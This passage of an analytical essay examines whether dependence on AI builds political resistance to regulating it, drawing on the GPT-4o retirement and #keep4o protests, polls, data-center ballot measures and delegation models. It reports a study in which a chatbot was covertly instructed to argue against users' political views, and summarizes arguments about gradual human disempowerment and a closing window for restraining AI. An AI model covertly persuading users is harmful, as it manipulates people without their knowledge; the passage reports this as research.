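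### Keeping a service or asking for more

Users in these disputes were defending a service they already had. New York's riders came closest to asking for more in 2015, because the proposed cap would only have slowed Uber's growth. But Uber still appealed to them by warning of a loss, in the form of longer waits. Uber and TikTok also organized their users and supplied the message, whereas the people who campaigned in 2025 to keep an AI model had to organize against its maker.

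The absence of demands for expansion may be poor evidence of what users want. People can get more of a private service by using it more, whereas a pension grows only if legislators vote for it. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission counted 4.9 percent more Uber and Lyft trips in December 2025 than a year earlier, although the city had slightly fewer licensed for-hire vehicles. Those who told the commission they would benefit from new licenses were drivers and the companies that dispatch them.

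## The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the AI model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for more than a year. OpenAI replaced it with a newer model, GPT-5, in August 2025, and some users protested so strongly that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. Six months later, OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT anyway.

### What OpenAI withdrew and when

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT without a notice period (Willison 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Old conversations reopened in GPT-5. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". The model reappeared that weekend behind a settings option (Thurrott, *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside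 New GPT-5 Controls*). OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* cover the later changes in 2025, and its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* covers those of early 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | Made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o |
| August 12, 2025 | Put GPT-4o back in the menu for all paying users |
| August 15, 2025 | Made GPT-5's default personality warmer |
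| January 29, 2026 | Announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT |
| February 13, 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| April 3, 2026 | Ended an exception for customized chatbots on business and education plans |

Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, but users got 15 days. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming and preferred the model's conversational style and warmth. It said it was retiring the model now because newer models had improved in these respects and nearly all usage had shifted to GPT-5.2, with only 0.1 percent of users still choosing GPT-4o each day. Retiring old models would also let the company focus on the ones most people used.

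OpenAI did not specify which users it had counted to get 0.1 percent. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1 percent of them would be 700,000 people. But only paying users could choose GPT-4o. If, hypothetically, 5 percent of users paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose it. A daily count also leaves out people who used the model once or twice a week, and more people would have used it if it had still been the default.

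### Dependence and attachment in 1,482 posts

The protesters used the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts made with the hashtag on X between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers coded every post against ten categories, and a post could fit several.

About 13 percent of the posts expressed practical dependence. These users had learned the model's quirks and built their work around them, and one called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". About 27 percent expressed emotional attachment, and 6 percent expressed both. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Most of the remaining posts fit none of the ten categories.

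Practical dependence resembles the lock-in that makes drivers defend roads, since users had put effort into one model and could not transfer all of it to another. Attachment is different because a driver can replace a car with another that does the same job, while Rui's user accepted no other model as a substitute. Lai suggests this is why few people wrote about moving to a competitor and many put pressure on OpenAI instead.

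Lai also used lists of words and phrases to test whether losing the choice of model had made the protest more political. Demands about users' rights appeared in 28 percent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and in 15 percent of the others. They appeared in 52 percent of the 31 posts with the most coercive language, such as "forced" or "imposed". The language of grief showed no such pattern. Lai concludes that taking away the choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest. But the two measures overlap, because someone who complains of being forced to switch is already close to claiming a right to choose. Accounts also averaged about four posts each, so a few prolific users could have produced much of the result for the 31 posts.

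### Eight months of protest

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a larger study, traces how the campaign developed after its first week. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini to classify the 57,419 that were clear enough.

| Main theme | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's response, and trust in the company | 15.3% |
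| Experiences with GPT-4o | 14.9% |
| Collective action, such as petitions | 10.9% |
| User rights and AI governance | 9.7% |
| What made GPT-4o distinctive | 9.5% |
| OpenAI's changes to how the model behaved | 7.9% |
| How OpenAI handled the transition | 6.7% |
| Alternatives to GPT-4o | 2.3% |
| No clear theme | 22.8% |

Few posts discussed alternatives, which fits Lai's observation about competitors. But people who had found an alternative had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o.

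Just under half of the posts made a specific demand. Of these, 42 percent asked OpenAI to restore or keep GPT-4o, 46 percent wanted the company to explain or take responsibility for its decisions, and 21 percent objected to its interventions in the model's behavior. Since September 2025, OpenAI had sometimes switched sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o, and had presented this as a safety measure. Opposition to the switching is the best evidence in these studies that attached users will resist a safety restriction, although the 21 percent also includes complaints about other changes.

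These percentages are provisional. Wu has checked the coding of users' reasons on a sample of 200 posts. Agreement between one human reader and the majority of five AI models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wu has not yet checked the coding of themes and demands, so small differences between rows of the table mean little.

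### Japanese and English posts

Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, argues that once people are attached to an AI system, companies and regulators have little time left to change it without a backlash. He collected 150 posts and comments from August 8 and 9, 2025, most of them from X, and sorted each into one of six categories. Attachment was the main content of 78 percent of the 74 Japanese posts and 38 percent of the 76 English ones.

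A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is not evidence about regulation. Naito did not record whether the writers accepted or rejected any rule, and OpenAI's decision was not a rule. He also did not compare how willing attached users and other users were to accept an update. To support his argument, he would at least have to show that Japanese users were also more opposed to changes in AI systems, but he measured only attachment. He attributes the gap to Japanese users' stronger sense of connection to others, but it could also come from differences in who posts on X in each country.

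The coding was also less consistent than Naito reports. He gives a kappa of 0.82 between himself and an AI model, but he also counts 27 disagreements in 150 posts. That is 82 percent agreement before correcting for chance, which implies a kappa of about 0.7. The lower kappa would not remove the difference between the languages. To test the link with regulation properly, researchers would need to measure people's attachment before any dispute and then ask them about a specific rule, such as one requiring companies to withdraw models that fail a safety test.

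None of these studies can show how common attachment to GPT-4o was among ChatGPT's users, because users who welcomed GPT-5 or did not notice the change had no reason to post under a protest hashtag.

### Winning in August, losing in February

The protest began as Pierson's account of retrenchment would predict. A small group suffered a loss it cared about intensely and could easily trace to OpenAI. The group organized within hours and won a concession in a day.

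But OpenAI had other problems that week besides attached users. GPT-5 had launched badly, and a fault in the system that chose between its versions sent questions to the wrong one, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. People with no affection for GPT-4o were complaining too. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that some subscribers were canceling. Restoring the model was probably also easy, because OpenAI was still running it for developers who used it in their own products.

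Posts on X under the campaign's hashtag peaked around the retirement in February 2026, by Wu's count, so the volume of protest cannot explain why users won the first time and lost the second. Altman had said the previous August that how long GPT-4o stayed would depend on usage. Counting users gives equal weight to those who would be heartbroken and those who would barely notice. It therefore favors a large, indifferent majority over a small, devoted minority, whereas lobbying a legislature usually favors the minority.

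The number of people with something to lose also fell in the months in between. OpenAI made its newer models warmer and let users adjust their tone, which was a form of compensation. It had restored GPT-4o only to paying users, which separated them from people on the free plan. New users started on GPT-5 and had little reason to look for an older model, so GPT-4o's constituency could hardly grow, unlike that of Social Security, which gains new pensioners every year. OpenAI may not have planned any of this to weaken the protest. Its stated purpose was to give people time to move, but that would have weakened the protest too.

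Users who opposed GPT-4o's retirement had less leverage over OpenAI than pensioners have over Congress. Pensioners have AARP and can vote in every election. The Keep4o campaign had a hashtag and petitions, and a ChatGPT subscriber who threatened to stop paying $20 a month could do so only once. No rule required OpenAI to get anyone's consent, whereas a bill to cut Social Security has to pass both chambers of Congress.

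Customers with more money at stake got better terms. Business and education plans kept GPT-4o in their customized chatbots for seven more weeks. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a separate policy that lets organizations switch on some older models for a limited time while they adapt. Developers kept access to GPT-4o through the API, which connects OpenAI's models to other software, and will lose it on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). In principle an individual could use the API too, but four days after the February retirement OpenAI withdrew the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT. Unlike the hospitals that defended Medicaid, the organizations that used GPT-4o had their own arrangements and less reason to join the protest.

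The campaign may have improved how OpenAI retires other models. In May 2026 the company gave users 30 days' notice for one older model and 90 for another, according to its *Model Release Notes*, though it did not say the protest was the reason. Some supporters have since changed their demand. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that one of them asked OpenAI in October 2026 to release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. People could then run GPT-4o without OpenAI, and the company could not take it away again.

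### What users lost

When GPT-4o was retired, ChatGPT's users had a newer model the same day, whereas a pensioner whose check stops has no replacement for it. Many protesters said the newer model was not a real substitute and had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the claim about empathy by putting three models through 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. They ran each conversation five times, and an automated system scored the 2,100 replies out of 10.

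| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.7 | 9.3 |

The difference in empathy could easily be due to chance. The newer model was better at noticing that someone was in danger, especially in a conversation with a minor about self-harm, but more willing to give advice better left to professionals. OpenAI therefore had a possible safety reason to retire GPT-4o, although its announcement did not give one.

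These scores do not show that the users were mistaken. Keeman and Keeman tested a small GPT-5 model, while the paying users who lost GPT-4o in February moved to GPT-5.2. All the empathy scores were close to the top of the scale, leaving little room for a difference to appear. Ten scripted messages also cannot reproduce months of conversation with a model whose style the user knows.

No government took part in the dispute, so it is limited evidence about resistance to regulation. If a legislature ordered a popular model off the market, the company would probably side with its users, as Uber and TikTok did. Users could also blame elected officials. GPT-4o's defenders might therefore have done better against a government than they did against OpenAI. But they might not have opposed every kind of regulation, since a law requiring AI companies to give long notice and explain their decisions would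 have met several of their demands.

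## Whether dependence on AI builds support for more delegation

GPT-4o's defenders wanted to keep one model, and OpenAI overruled them. Some researchers worry about dependence on a much larger scale. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing it. Governments and companies pay attention to ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, people lose much of that leverage. The process could reinforce itself, because companies that grow rich by replacing workers can lobby for rules that let them replace more.

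*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) treats dependence on AI as an obstacle to regulating it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development. He lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain that development. Many are technical, such as the spread of untracked chips, but one is "societal dependence and public support". He argues that as the economy, the military and daily life come to rely on AI, restraint would do more visible harm, and investors commit money on the assumption that progress will continue. People may also like what AI does for them or believe companies' promises. Barnett thinks this would be difficult to reverse, though he expects job losses and malicious uses of AI to turn some people against it. He offers no polling evidence either way.

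Dependence could lead people to defend the AI they already use, which would be self-reinforcing feedback. It could also make them want to hand over more tasks and decisions, which would be accelerating feedback. The difference matters for Barnett's proposal, which would prohibit training new models above a set amount of computing power but let people go on using existing ones. People have little reason to fight that rule if they only want to keep today's chatbot, but they have good reason if they expect next year's model to cure a disease.

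Delegation also differs from losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people may delegate a great deal and still keep the right to decide, the means to replace the system and institutions that can change the arrangement.

### Who has something to lose

More than a billion people use AI, but many of them would lose only a convenience if one product disappeared. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 42 percent of US adults used chatbots to search for information and 38 percent of employed adults used them for tasks at work. Ten percent used them for emotional support and 4 percent, about ten million people, for companionship. These are the uses most likely to produce the attachment that GPT-4o's defenders felt. But people who mainly look things up can quickly switch to a competing chatbot, so a rule that removed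 one product would probably meet less resistance than one that restricted them all.

Companies have more to lose. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 44 percent of employed Americans used AI for work in the summer of 2026, up from 32 percent in late 2024, and that 31 percent said their job required it. A company that has dismissed the people who used to do a task would have to hire and train new ones to return to the old method. It may also belong to a trade association that can lobby for it, much as hospitals lobbied for Medicaid. Yet most companies can buy from several AI developers, so they have no reason to protect any one of them.

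Government agencies could become dependent in the same way. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, argue that agencies that automate their work may lose the expertise to do it themselves, although their study did not measure whether this has happened. In England in 2020, the government used an algorithm to set school exam grades during the pandemic and dropped it within days when students protested. It could do this because teachers had already submitted their own grades. An agency with no such alternative might have to keep running a system that the public hated.

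AI companies and their investors have a stake in AI policy whether or not users come to depend on AI. In August 2025 a group of them launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on the 2026 midterms, to support candidates who favor light regulation. But Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

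Barnett also fears that companies will use their own AI systems to turn the public against restraint. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026) suggests that doing this secretly would be hard. It describes an experiment on a chatbot platform with 3,160 participants. For eight weeks, some used an ordinary chatbot and others used one told to argue covertly against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. A company could therefore expect more from arguing openly, but regulators and customers would notice. The experiment did not test opinions about AI itself.

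### Data centers at the ballot box

Local governments can come to rely on the taxes that data centers pay. Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that data centers supplied as much as 31 percent of local revenue in the state's established markets, but that a typical building employed only about 50 people full-time once it was finished. Residents benefit mostly through lower taxes or better-funded schools, which they cannot easily trace to the data centers, though they can see the buildings and some can hear them.

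On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire. Capital B reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Because the measures dealt with construction, they show little support for expansion, but they are weaker evidence about what a county would do if it already depended on revenue from data centers.

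The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of US adults who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July. Opposition rose by about as much among the more than 1,200 people who answered both surveys, so the increase did not come from interviewing different people. It could be a thermostatic response to a building boom or a reaction to electricity bills.

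Data center developers may be able to win some support by offering local benefits. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) describes a May 2026 Morning Consult poll in which 34 percent of adults initially supported data centers and 47 percent opposed them. When the pollster added a package that included lower electric bills, 500 local jobs and money for schools, support rose to 50 percent and opposition fell to 24. No single benefit was enough on its own. Pierson described this kind of compensation, but the benefits in the poll were hypothetical. The network released the poll on the day of a gala whose sponsors included Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia.

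### Do users oppose regulation?

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Many of those who said too fast must have been users themselves. Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026) allows a rough check on a related question. It found that 62 percent of adults opposed building more data centers in the United States and 26.5 percent never used AI. Even if every non-user was opposed, about 36 percent of adults both used AI and opposed more construction, which is nearly half of all users.

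Annenberg's June and July survey compared AI users with non-users. Heavy users were people who had used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month.

| Opinion | Heavy users | Light users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the country over ten years | 29% | 14% | 9% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 63% | 70% | 71% |
| Government has done too much | 6% | 8% | 13% |
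| Oppose new data centers in their area | 60% | 60% | 64% |

Heavy users were three times as likely as non-users to expect AI to be good for the country, but most of them still wanted more regulation. The two groups differed by 8 points on whether government had done too little, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The gap between parties was larger, with 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans saying government had done too little.

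The Morning Consult poll suggests a larger divide. Morning Consult defined heavy users more narrowly, as the 18 percent of adults who used AI several times a day. These users trusted an AI company's chief executive over their member of Congress on regulation, by 44 to 34 percent, while the public as a whole leaned toward Congress. Two-thirds of them supported a local data center, compared with 17 percent of Annenberg's heavy users, although Annenberg also let people answer "neither". Annenberg's figures are the better guide to the whole population because it drew its panel by probability sampling. The most intensive users may still be a constituency for AI, but a single poll cannot show that their use of AI caused their support for it.

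*Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) uses a survey from August 2024 and has the same limitation. Generative AI users had about 1.7 times the odds of a more positive view of AI's impact, after adjustments for age, education, ideology and other characteristics. Using AI may have improved their view of it, or people who already viewed it favorably may have been quicker to try it.

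*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment that can separate these explanations. In July 2023, the researchers gave 1,041 working-age British adults three tasks: improving a work email, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. They randomly encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. The people encouraged to use it came to see AI as more beneficial and less of a threat to humanity, and became less likely to support government limits on it. They also moved to the left on social policy. The researchers suggest that these participants expected to gain from AI themselves but worried about people who would not.

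This is the best evidence that using AI changes views on regulation, but it measures a first impression more than dependence. The whole survey took about half an hour, and every participant already had a ChatGPT account. Opinions that people report minutes after a useful demonstration may not last.

Longer studies do not show support growing with dependence. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. By the end, they rated themselves as more dependent on AI, but their positive attitudes toward it had weakened slightly, and their negative attitudes did too in the later months. They seem to have come to see AI as ordinary. The study was small and had no comparison group, so something other than AI use may explain the changes.

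The Rutgers surveys show a similar pattern nationally. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 to 72 percent. Confidence that AI would act in the public interest stayed at about 46 percent, while the share who said AI made them angry rose from 19 to 30 percent. If use makes people more confident, something else must have cancelled the effect. Daily users were about as likely to be worried as everyone else (48 percent against 50).

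Users might change their minds as they learn more about AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it. But using AI may not teach people much about it. In the Rutgers survey, 82 percent of daily users said they understood the basics of AI, compared with 59 percent of all adults. When asked to judge twelve statements about AI, daily users got an average of 49 percent right, and all adults got 48 percent.

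People can also tell a pollster that AI needs more regulation without giving anything up. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes people who wanted stronger oversight but also wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI. Support for regulation might fall if a proposed rule would take away a tool people use, but none of these polls tested that.

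### Advice and final decisions

In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or faster medical treatment. Depending on the decision, 45 to 54 percent did not want AI involved at all. Support was higher for using AI as an assistant, at 34 percent for hiring and 26 percent for parole.

People delegate more readily in their own lives. In the Morning Consult poll, 58 percent of heavy users had acted on AI's advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere. The two findings are compatible. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice about a tax form chose to ask and can ignore the answer, but a loan applicant rejected by an AI system didn't choose the system or the result. Growing private use is therefore poor evidence that people want AI to have authority over them.

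Wuttke and colleagues tested how people react when a government delegates its work. Their analysis covered 1,198 British adults, each of whom read three scenarios, about taxes, welfare applications and the risk of granting a defendant bail. The researchers chose at random which of five versions of each scenario a person read:

- Officials do the work, as they do now.
- AI does it, with benefits such as greater efficiency.
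- AI brings the same benefits, but government comes to depend on it and loses the human capacity to do the work.
- AI brings the same benefits, but people cannot fully challenge its decisions.
- AI brings the same benefits, but nobody can see clearly how it decides.

Reading only about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but also made people feel they had less control over government decisions. The warning about dependence lowered trust below its level in the version with human officials and raised the feeling of lost control from 4.14 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. The other two warnings had similar effects. Depending on the warning, 65.6 to 70.5 percent of respondents then wanted the state to use less AI.

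The version without a warning also seems to have produced a thermostatic response. Only 23 percent of people who read about a helpful AI system wanted the state to use more AI, compared with 45.4 percent of those who read about human officials. Wuttke and colleagues think the scenario had satisfied much of the demand. The paper also reports 45.4 percent for a different measure, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

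These results count against the idea that people who see their government depending on AI will want it to delegate more. But the respondents only read about dependence and had nothing to lose if the system disappeared. A claimant whose payments arrive faster because of AI might answer differently. The three warnings also had about the same effect, which suggests that people were reacting to bad news about AI in general rather than to irreversibility in particular.

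Lower support would not necessarily reduce delegation either. An agency that had already lost its experienced staff might keep using AI even if most of the public wanted less of it. In the thermostatic model, R would be negative but policy would not change.

### When checking costs too much

Institutions can become dependent on AI even if nobody wants them to. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to AI, or hand it to AI and check the result. The worker chooses the option with the most personal benefit after subtracting effort. The employer cares more about whether the task succeeds and less about the worker's effort.

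In the example, the worker alone succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. The worker gains 8 points from success and loses 6 from failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. The worker's effort counts in full for the worker and at 30 percent for the employer. The table uses these settings for a task that takes the worker 2.5 points of effort. The last row is for a worker who is good at spotting the AI's mistakes and redoes the task after finding one.

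| What the worker does | Chance of success | Value to worker | Value to employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task alone | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks well | 83% | 4.5 | 9.3 |

When a worker who is good at checking AI's output uses it, both the worker and the employer benefit. A worker who cannot spot its mistakes still gains by delegating, because the saved effort is worth more to them than the lost accuracy, but the employer gets worse work than before. This happens even though the worker is not lazy and judges the AI's quality correctly. A small difference in the effort a task requires can also change behavior abruptly. A worker who cannot catch errors does everything by hand if the task takes 1.3 points of effort but delegates everything if it takes 1.5.

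Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, asks what happens when many people make this choice, and adapts Arthur's model of increasing returns:

benefit of delegating = quality of the results ÷ effort + r × number of people delegating

The number r measures how much each person gains from working the way others do. In Arthur's model, wider adoption always makes a technology more attractive. Hila adds that quality may fall once delegation passes a certain level, because undetected errors spread and people lose the skill to find them.

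Suppose that effort is 1 and r is 0.1. When 20 people delegate and quality is 8, each gets 8 + 2 = 10. When 80 people delegate and quality has fallen to 5, each gets 5 + 8 = 13. Delegating has become more attractive even though the results are worse. With 80 people delegating, quality would have to drop below 2 before delegating became less attractive than at the start.

Careful workers may then feel forced to stop checking their work, since colleagues who skip the checks produce more. Hila compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all checked their work but each person gains by skipping the checks. This pattern could break down if errors multiplied and nobody could tell good work from bad. Employers and governments could also change the incentives by auditing work or requiring people to disclose how they used AI.

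Both models are theoretical and neither includes voters, but they describe how dependence could grow without public support. They also suggest that any backlash could come late, because people cannot turn against a system over errors that nobody has found.

### How far the comparison with social programs goes

Loss aversion should apply to AI as it does to pensions. A rule that took a working tool away from millions of people would impose a loss they could easily trace to the government. Resistance would be stronger where people had no alternative, as when a company no longer employs anyone who can do the work or a student has never learned to write without help. Restricting AI is likely to be easier before people have arranged their lives around it, as with Britain's SERPS pension, which had few recipients when the government cut it.

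Restricting future models would probably meet less resistance than restricting current ones, because people usually defend what they hope for less fiercely than what they already have. Investors are the main exception, since they have already paid for data centers expecting better models.

AI users also lack pensioners' widely shared belief that they have earned their benefits. A subscriber who pays $20 a month for a chatbot has bought a month of service. AI users don't share one provider or have an organization like AARP, either. An unhappy ChatGPT user can try Claude or Gemini, while a patient on Medicaid usually has no comparable insurance to turn to. Any single AI company would have less of the platform power that helped Uber as long as its users can leave so easily.

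The costs of AI also fall differently from those of Social Security. Most people who pay Social Security taxes expect to draw a pension one day, which gives them a reason to accept the cost. A family whose electricity bill rises because of a data center, or a translator who loses work to AI, may get little or nothing in return. Such losses give people a reason to organize, and in the local votes of 2026 opponents of data centers proved stronger than any constituency the industry had built.

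But unlike critics of a pension increase, those opponents have to get a new law passed, because companies and individuals can hand more work to AI without a vote in any legislature. Rules that let a minority block legislation would therefore help AI companies even if most voters wanted restraint.
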